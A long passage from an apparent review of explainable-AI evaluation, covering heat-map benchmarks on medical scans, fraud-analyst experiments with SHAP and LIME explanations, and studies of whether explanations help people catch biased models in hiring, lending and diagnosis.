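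*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanation methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. On a deletion test, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, attention rollout 0.413 and a random order 0.512. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses worsened its score to 0.475, so much of its lead came from explaining a specific diagnosis. That is an advantage for a doctor who wants to know why the model called a scan malignant.

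### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

A 2022 benchmark compared heat maps with radiologists' markings of ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings on 668 X-rays to provide the reference, and three others outlined them separately to show how closely experts agree. The researchers scored seven methods by two measures. Intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index applied to areas instead of lists of features, divides the area the map and the reference share by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the map's hottest point lies inside the reference outline.

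Grad-CAM generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worse on small and irregularly shaped findings, as expected with a grid of only 14 by 14 cells covering an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. It beat the radiologists' IoU on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The radiologists didn't agree perfectly with each other, and their best IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

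Looser localization tests can make a method look much better. On everyday photographs, Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three models, but the boxes were so large that a random point would have scored about 0.6. When they measured the share of the heat that fell inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 to 0.60 on those models.

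### Why a faithful map can miss the lesion

In the chest X-ray benchmark, the model detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, well (AUC 0.969), but the point Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Either the Grad-CAM map failed to show what the model relied on, or the model relied on something else in the image.

Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs by relying on the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and so get a poor localization score, but it would be very useful to a hospital because it would show that the model may fail on patients who haven't been treated yet.

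Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. Their models answer written questions about X-rays, such as whether there is evidence of a certain disease. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when software repainted the marked region to remove the finding, and kept its answer when software repainted everything else. In the resulting 1,880 cases, the marked region really did drive the answer, so a map that misses it is wrong. These are some of the results, in percent:

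| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 |

Precision is the share of the map's area that lies in the marked region, and recall is the share of the marked region that the map covers. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on two of the three datasets, but its recall of 99.9% shows that it highlighted nearly the whole X-ray, so a box around the entire image would have worked about as well.

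The scores may be a little too low. Xiong and colleagues turned each heat map into boxes with a uniform threshold, which can distort a good map. A model might also use only part of the marked region, and a precise map of that part would get low recall. MedFocus, their own method, covers one part of the anatomy at a time and measures the effect on the answer. It takes its list of body parts from ImaGenome, which probably helps it on that dataset, and its lead over occlusion on VinDr-CXR is small.

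The breast MRI study shows the opposite problem. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues present, every diagnosis-specific method highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist might have trusted them all equally, but the methods' deletion scores across the test set ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Grad-CAM tied for the best score, although its map of that scan was more diffuse than the others.

### Eleven methods on three architectures

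*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested whether a method that works well on one kind of model and image also works well on others. It compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and ten medical datasets in MedMNIST v2. The study used up to 5,000 images from each dataset, though the breast ultrasound test set has only 156.

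They ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks, so 1 is the best possible result and 6 is the middle. This table shows the leaders:

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Grad-CAM (2.17) | SmoothGrad (2.83) |
| CT scans | Plain gradients, blur IG (4.83) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Grad-CAM (4.22) |
| Eye scans | SmoothGrad (2.33) | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Integrated gradients (4.08) |
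| Microscope images | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (4.17) | Grad-CAM (3.06) | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Skin photographs | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Occlusion (2.83) |
| Breast ultrasound | Plain gradients (3.83) | IG with SmoothGrad (3.67) | Occlusion (4.00) |
| Overall | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |

Blur IG, guided IG and IG-IDGI are variants of integrated gradients (IG) that change the path from the baseline to the image or filter out noise along it.

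Method rankings carried over poorly between models. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base. Calculated from the published overall ranks, the rank correlation is about 0.35 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.42 between ViT-Base and CLIP, and 0.58 between ResNet-50 and CLIP. These correlations fall to about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.45 without one method, a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions. Kowsar and colleagues included it as a lower bound, and it came last overall on all three models, although it beat five of the ten other methods on CT scans with CLIP.

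The best method also depended on the metric. These are the leaders on everyday photographs:

| Metric | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (high is good) | Grad-CAM, 0.630 | Grad-CAM, 0.525 | IG with SmoothGrad, 0.397 |
| Deletion (low is good) | Guided IG, 0.038 | Guided IG, 0.068 | IG-IDGI, 0.062 |
| PIC and AIC (high is good) | Grad-CAM, 0.724 | Grad-CAM, 0.708 | Grad-CAM, 0.595 |
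| Infidelity (low is good) | SmoothGrad, 0.075 | Guided IG, 0.090 | Integrated gradients, 0.131 |
| Sensitivity (low is good) | Occlusion, 0 | IG with SmoothGrad, 0.152 | IG-IDGI, 0.153 |

Sensitivity measures stability. PIC and AIC start from a blurred image, restore the most important regions first and track how the model's confidence and its correctness recover. Kowsar and colleagues call these two localization metrics, but neither uses a doctor's markings, so the benchmark doesn't test whether any map highlights the lesion.

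On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Its coarse map quickly restores the whole object during insertion, but it also includes a lot of the surroundings, so the early steps of deletion remove many pixels that don't matter. Picard and colleagues showed that insertion scores come mostly from unrealistic images, which is a reason for some caution about Grad-CAM's insertion result.

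### Problems in the published scores

The per-dataset results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* don't match the main table. For ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM leads the main table with an average rank of 2.67, but its average rank is 4.50 in the supplement, behind guided backpropagation at 3.83. For CLIP, SmoothGrad's average rank worsens from 2.83 in the main table to 5.50 in the supplement, where IG-IDGI leads instead.

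PIC and AIC also have identical values for every method on the photographs, and on all ten medical datasets with ResNet-50, though they should differ because one measures confidence and the other correctness. The average ranks therefore count one result twice, which favors Grad-CAM on photographs. On the retina and tissue datasets, ResNet-50 assigned every image to the same class, and all 11 methods scored 0.500 on both metrics.

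Occlusion's perfect sensitivity score on ResNet-50 is also doubtful, because a change to the image should alter the effect of covering a square at least slightly. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the score to the method's fixed sliding window, but the window is also fixed on ViT-Base, where occlusion scored 0.467. The infidelity scores are hard to interpret because infidelity depends on the size of an explanation's values, and the researchers had rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1.

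They conclude that training affects which method works best, because the methods ranked differently on ViT-Base and CLIP even though both models use the same architecture with 32-pixel patches. However, the supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches for the photographs, so the architecture may explain part of the difference. These problems weaken their guide to choosing a method for each model and type of scan more than they weaken the broad finding that no method is best everywhere.

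### LATEC and disagreement between metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a larger benchmark that covers 17 methods and 20 metrics. With different models and datasets, these give 7,560 combinations. The data include photographs, retina scans and three-dimensional scans of organs.

Klein and colleagues tested whether different metrics for the same quality, such as faithfulness, ranked a method similarly. They counted the metrics as agreeing if the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. About 10% of random rankings would pass this test. For occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods, the metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases. One attention-based method ranked first of 17 methods on three faithfulness metrics for images and last on another.

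The metrics usually gave similar results for KernelSHAP, mostly poor ones. On images, it ranked between 8th and 17th for faithfulness. Klein and colleagues advise against using KernelSHAP and LIME on images, where the results depend heavily on how the picture is divided into regions.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each one separately, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. They suggest trying expected gradients first, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines instead of relying on one. It did well on faithfulness and stability but came last on all three measures of simplicity for images. Klein and colleagues distrust those measures because they give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to one compact region. Nishankar and colleagues tested the same method under the name GradientSHAP, and on ResNet-50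 only LIME was more sensitive to small changes in the image. Expected gradients is a reasonable starting point, but how well it ranks depends on the metrics.

The two benchmarks' results also seem to conflict on whether rankings carry over. Klein and colleagues found that they usually do, across both datasets and architectures. Nishankar and colleagues compared eight architectures and found an average rank correlation of only 0.35. But that figure comes from a localization test, which used boxes around objects, and LATEC did not test localization. Klein and colleagues also found an exception in Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose rankings varied more between architectures. This matters for hospitals because Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used methods on medical images.

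Klein and colleagues advise against Grad-CAM for three-dimensional scans, where its maps were blocky. However, it was among the best methods on the breast MRI scans. The MRI model processes each scan as a series of flat slices, which may have preserved more detail.

### What small test images can show

The standard images in MedMNIST v2 are only 28 by 28 pixels. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged smaller images to 224 by 224, but enlarging adds no detail. Shrinking an X-ray from 2,000 pixels across to 28 makes each pixel cover an area about 71 original pixels wide, so a small nodule may disappear into a single gray pixel.

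Like the old credit datasets, these small images can still provide a fair test of faithfulness, and they need so little compute that researchers can compare many methods. But they can't show whether a heat map would highlight a small tumor on a full-size scan, where a model might rely on fine textures that are lost when the image is shrunk.

Kowsar and colleagues also scored only images that the model had classified correctly. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about how the maps behave when the model is wrong, which is when doctors most need a warning.

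## Fraud analysts working with and without explanations

The tests so far scored explanations without anyone using them to make a decision. To find out whether explanations help people decide, researchers need an application-grounded test, in which real users do their real job. Two overlapping research teams ran such tests at the online retailer whose fraud model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. Both tests involved the same three professional fraud analysts, who review the payments with middling scores.

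### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used payments from November 2019 because the retailer already knew which were fraudulent. They chose the sample so that about half were fraudulent. For the first 200 payments, the analysts saw only the data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. In the last stage, they saw the score and an explanation, with 300 payments each for LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there. Every explanation listed six of the model's 111 features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

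| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

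The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them 15 seconds faster per payment but lowered their accuracy by 11 points. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant.

Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but their gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, wrongly describe it as significant. TreeSHAP's nine-point gain came close, with a p-value of about 0.06 in a simple test, but this rises to about 0.17 after correcting for the comparison of three methods.

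Accuracy was low in every arm. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so approving every payment would have been right about half the time. The analysts who had only the score did barely better than that, and they rejected less than a quarter of the payments. Only 15% of the payments they normally review are fraudulent, so they probably expected much less fraud than the sample contained.

The analysts found LIME helpful for deciding quickly less often than the other two methods. LIME's explanations were repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them. The analysts still agreed most often when they had LIME, but that result means little because the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 13 payments that all three analysts reviewed.

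### Percent dollar regret

The second experiment was closer to the analysts' daily work. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in each arm. The analysts could approve a payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system. Two new arms were placebos. In one, the explanations listed random features, and in the other they listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

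They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money:

percent dollar regret = money lost through wrong decisions / money the retailer would make if every decision were right

If an analyst approves a legitimate order of $100, the retailer earns $100 now and, by the researchers' estimate, another $300 from the customer's later purchases, so approving it is worth $400. If the analyst rejects the order, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer for good. The expected loss is 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80, and the regret on this order is 80/400, or 20%.

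If the order is fraudulent and the analyst approves it, the loss is $300, which covers the refund, the goods, the card company's fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Rejecting it costs nothing. A missed fraud is almost four times as expensive as a wrongly rejected order of the same value. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague decides an escalated payment correctly but takes 600 seconds.

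These amounts are estimates based on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts, but the findings stayed the same when the researchers varied the amounts. The measure also avoids a serious problem with accuracy, which is that an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any arm. If all orders had the same value, that analyst's regret would be (15 × 300) / (85 × 400), or 13.2%.

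### Results of the second experiment

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Mean time | Time without the escalation penalty | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
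| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

None of the differences in regret was significant, so the order of the methods in that column could easily be due to chance. Analysts were faster (p = 0.0001) and more accurate (p = 0.03) with the score alone than with the data alone, and the share of payments they escalated fell by more than half (p = 0.003). Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP slowed them down by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03), while LIME's six-second slowdown was not significant. Irrelevant details also slowed them down, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.08).

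The fourth column subtracts 600 seconds for each escalated payment. With that time removed, the score appears to have saved the analysts themselves less than six seconds per payment, and most of the 28-second gain appears to have come from fewer escalations. The analysts took at least as long with the placebo explanations as with the real ones. TreeSHAP has a longer total time than random features only because the analysts escalated more payments with it.

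LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret. The analysts caught the same share of frauds with LIME as with random features and rejected fewer legitimate orders, so the frauds they missed with LIME must have been more expensive. A few large orders can cause this, so the result is not enough to conclude that LIME is the most harmful method.

The analysts caught fewer frauds in all five arms with explanations, real or fake, than with the score alone. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop from 49% to around 39% amounts to eight payments and may be chance. The drop to 29.9% with irrelevant details is harder to attribute to chance. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.02, before correcting for multiple comparisons, although Amarasinghe and colleagues call that arm's results similar to those with the score alone.

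### Confidence against performance

After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were and whether they had enough information. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised this share by more than 10 additional percentage points (p < 0.001), and ratings of the information rose by a similar amount. If the retailer had relied only on these ratings, it would have concluded that the explanations worked.

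With the placebo explanations, the analysts' confidence fell to about what it was with the score alone. They rated the information as much worse than before, even though they still had all the data and the score. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but the sensible ones didn't improve their decisions. Their confidence had little to do with how they acted. They escalated the fewest payments with the two placebos, although unsure analysts should escalate more.

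### Why the two experiments disagree

In the first experiment, the score seemed to reduce accuracy and explanations seemed to restore some of it. In the second, the score was useful and explanations only slowed the analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues take this as a warning that small design choices can reverse a study's conclusion. But they changed the fraud rate, the measure, the analysts' options and the sample size at once, so their experiment can't show which change was responsible.

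The published error rates allow a partial check. Suppose the analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate payments, but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent:

| What the analysts saw | First experiment, as published | First experiment at 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
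| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

The fraud rate alone explains why the data-only arm came first in the first experiment. At 15% fraud, all three explanation methods would have beaten it, and its accuracy would have been close to its result in the second experiment. The fraud rate doesn't explain the score-only arm's low accuracy. That arm would still have come last, ten points below its result in the second experiment. The apparent benefit of explanations therefore came from unusually low accuracy in one arm with 200 payments. Larger samples were probably the most important improvement in the second experiment, at least for judging explanations.

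The new measure, regret, changes the conclusion about the score but not the one about explanations. The score improved the analysts' accuracy but made no significant difference to regret, because they still missed half of the frauds. Explanations improved neither accuracy nor regret. The option to escalate can't have affected accuracy much, because the analysts used it for at most 6% of payments.

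### Three analysts at one retailer

Three people are a very small sample, even though they were all the analysts available for this work. The researchers assigned payments to the arms at random, and the slowdowns from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter remained after adjusting for differences between the analysts, so it is unlikely that one unusual analyst produced the result. We can't infer from it how staff at another company would react.

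The arms also ran in a fixed order: the data, the score, TreeSHAP, the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Practice usually makes people faster, so it may account for some of the time the score appeared to save, but it can't explain why the analysts slowed down again once they had explanations. By the end, they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would make the placebos look less harmful than they were.

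A sample with about 75 frauds per arm could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm. The findings also come from one retailer, one random forest and three methods from 2018 or earlier. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions, and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant data, rather than a list of features.

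### Eight versions of SHAP

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with more participants and newer variants of SHAP. It recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people on five datasets, which covered fraud, credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. The study compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features, and included a control without an explanation. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software and also employed most of the first experiment's team. The study therefore isn't independent of the earlier ones, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the failure of explanations.

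None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, with odds ratios ranging from 0.76 to 1.19. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, those ratios would mean 75% with the worst version and 83% with the best. These estimates are rough, and the true figure for the best version could be anywhere from about 77% to 87%, so a useful gain remains possible. Three of the versions, including the conditional one, clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%.

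Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the usual computed scores predict what people find helpful. The version with the best insertion score and the fewest important features was among those that participants most often called confusing. The version they found clearest had middling results on most computed scores. A bank that chose its method from a benchmark could therefore end up with one that its staff find confusing.

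Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others already knew Shapley values. One might expect people with that knowledge to benefit more than average from a SHAP chart, so the lack of improvement is more convincing.

### Explanations in other kinds of decisions

The fraud results fit the average of a much larger literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI supplied an explanation made no significant difference. That finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test with and without explanations.

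Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same experiments and found a possible reason for the disappointing average. Most participants never learned whether their decisions were right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range of uncertainty around that estimate includes zero.

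The fraud analysts got no feedback during the second experiment, and they said this was an important difference from their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned over several months when a highlighted feature was worth following. There is still little evidence for this, because participants got feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none compared the same task with and without it. Feedback on fraud also tends to arrive late, when the real cardholder disputes the payment, and Berger and colleagues point out that people learn less from delayed feedback.

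Medicine provides the best evidence that explanations can help professionals. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with an AI system's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also explained them (p = 0.013). The fraud experiments made the same comparison with far fewer experts. The gain among dermatologists was small and uneven. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

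Reviews of medical studies reach different conclusions depending on what they count. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of performance. Five reported that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, but many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received any AI help, so the improvement may come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. The same review also found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, though the fraud experiments suggest that such a rise does not reliably indicate better decisions.

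Explanations can only improve a decision if they give people something they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two experiments on this basis. Explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, where most people don't know which words to look for. They helped little with judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what readers could see for themselves. The fraud analysts were closer to the second situation, since they had years of experience and all the data in front of them. A list of six features could at most direct their attention.

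More persuasive explanations didn't help more people outperform the AI system in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the participants who saw only the system's predictions, 30% were more accurate than the system. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

A more promising approach is to design explanations around the decisions they are meant to improve. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model on records of how people had decided after reading its explanations. People had to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and their accuracy on this task is normally close to chance. With the trained explanations, they were right 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognize human texts, but none raised their accuracy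 on AI-written texts above 50%.

That experiment also used a language model as a cheaper substitute for human participants. Given the untrained explanations, the language model was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same explanations did little better than chance. Explanations trained on the language model's simulated decisions worked less well for people than those trained on human decisions.

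## Whether explanations reveal biased recommendations in hiring and diagnosis

The fraud experiments tested whether explanations improve decisions overall. Many supporters of explanations claim more narrowly that people who can see a model's reasons will notice improper ones and refuse to follow them. Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is a common example. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the tool learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A recruiter who saw that word highlighted as a reason for rejection would probably have objected. American regulators hope for similar scrutiny in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's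 *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Objections only improve decisions if people make them in the right cases. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting a model's correct recommendations and overriding its incorrect ones. Suppose the model is right in a share a of cases, and people override a share c of its correct recommendations and a share w of its incorrect ones. Then

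accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

If a model is right 90% of the time and an explanation leads people to override 10% of its recommendations at random, accuracy drops from 90% to 82%. To do better than the model, people would have to override its wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of its right ones.

### Highlighted words in short biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this on 600 members of the public recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who look for candidates online face similar tasks. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. An AI system recommended an answer for every biography and was right about eight of them. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes: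 it took three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

A third of the participants saw no explanation. For the others, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the model's recommendation. One group saw highlights from a model that used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other group saw highlights from a model that used only words that predict gender, including "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants got the same recommendations.

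| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Difference between women and men in how often people mistook professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, about the same as all three groups. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant (p = 0.26). Judging by the published spread of scores, gendered highlights changed accuracy by between −4 and +1 percentage points. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a big benefit, at least for these 14 biographies.

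*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that the override rate was 4.5 points higher with gendered highlights than with job-related ones. But the additional overrides were no more accurate. Participants who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. Correct and incorrect recommendations were affected in about the same proportion.

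Gendered highlights halved one gap between women and men, the difference in how often people mistook professors for teachers. People who saw the highlights made this mistake less often with women but more often with men. An auditor comparing error rates would call this an improvement, even though a recruiter would still misclassify about as many candidates. Even without explanations, people's decisions had a much smaller gap than the AI's, which got three of the four women professors wrong and none of the men.

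Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than they did without an explanation (p = 0.011), so they misclassified more male teachers as professors and the gender gaps grew. They also rated this AI one point fairer than the one with gendered highlights, although both made identical recommendations about the same people.

The experiment is a limited guide to hiring. The participants were not recruiters, and the AI was wrong 43% of the time, which few employers would accept. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlighting, so the experiment couldn't test whether a recruiter who saw gendered words highlighted for just a few candidates would take them as a warning about those candidates in particular.

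### Improper reasons and wrong answers

Overriding a model because its reasons look improper works only if improper reasons usually lead to wrong answers. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), which uses the same collection of biographies, the word "she" counted against the prediction "surgeon" in a model trained on unbalanced data. This is good evidence of bias, which a developer should fix, but it doesn't tell a recruiter whether a particular woman is a surgeon. Most women aren't surgeons, so the model would usually be right to predict another occupation, even for an improper reason.

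People can also be wrong about which reasons are improper. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) points out that some gendered words, such as "computer", are relevant to an occupation. A model that ignored all gendered words would lose useful information about both women and men.

The reverse problem is that a model can discriminate by using a stand-in for gender that looks harmless. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. A model helped them, and the researchers had deliberately made it biased against women. Some participants saw a version that used the applicant's gender. Others saw one that used the applicant's college instead, and some of the colleges were women's colleges. The researchers measured the fairness of decisions by

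parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

In each round of ten applicants, the model accepted two of the five women and three of the five men, for a parity of 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a parity below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

When the model used gender directly, people who saw an explanation were more likely to recognize that it was unfair. When it used the college, the explanation did not significantly change their fairness ratings. In both cases, explanations led people to accept fewer women, which made their decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalize the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

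This partly conflicts with the biography experiment, where gendered highlights made people override the AI more. One possible reason is that the biography explanations consisted entirely of gendered words, while the loan explanations showed gender alongside ordinary features such as occupation and loan size. Someone who disliked the use of gender could still find reasons in those other features to agree with the model.

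Explanations also raised accuracy in the loan experiment, but this result is hard to interpret. The researchers had added invented genders to real loan records so that women paid late more often. People could therefore score better by sharing the model's bias.

### Hospital clinicians and biased diagnoses

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, according to *The Hospitalist*. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The researchers measured the share of these judgments that were correct.

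The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI and the next six with it. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

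| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered accuracy from 73% without AI to about 62%, or about 64% when heat maps accompanied them. The difference of roughly two points was not statistically significant. If half of the six AI cases used biased models, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of at least three points either way. Heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but they very probably didn't prevent most of the loss of accuracy.

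The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients didn't have. When the model predicted pneumonia from age, the heat map highlighted features such as bone density, well away from the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected the clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

Clinicians seem to have faced a different problem from the people who read biographies. Anyone can see why the word "husband" is an odd reason to call someone a teacher, and those participants reacted, though not selectively. A colored patch on a collarbone is harder to interpret, because a clinician has to know that the color marks what the model relied on and then decide whether it reflects a fault in the model, a fault in the map or a real sign of disease. In the university's account, Jabbour similarly observes that clinicians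 have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. On a real ward, clinicians could examine the patient or ask a radiologist, which might prevent some errors. But maps used in practice are often less clear than those in the study, since many cover the relevant region poorly even when the model is right.

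### The case for better formats and training

Explanations have exposed faults in models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining how it worked revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could fail if hospitals changed their visiting patterns, and doctors might then act too late. This is a strong argument for giving explanations to the people who build and approve models, because they can look for patterns across many patients. Such faults are much harder to spot for a clinician with one patient and a few minutes.

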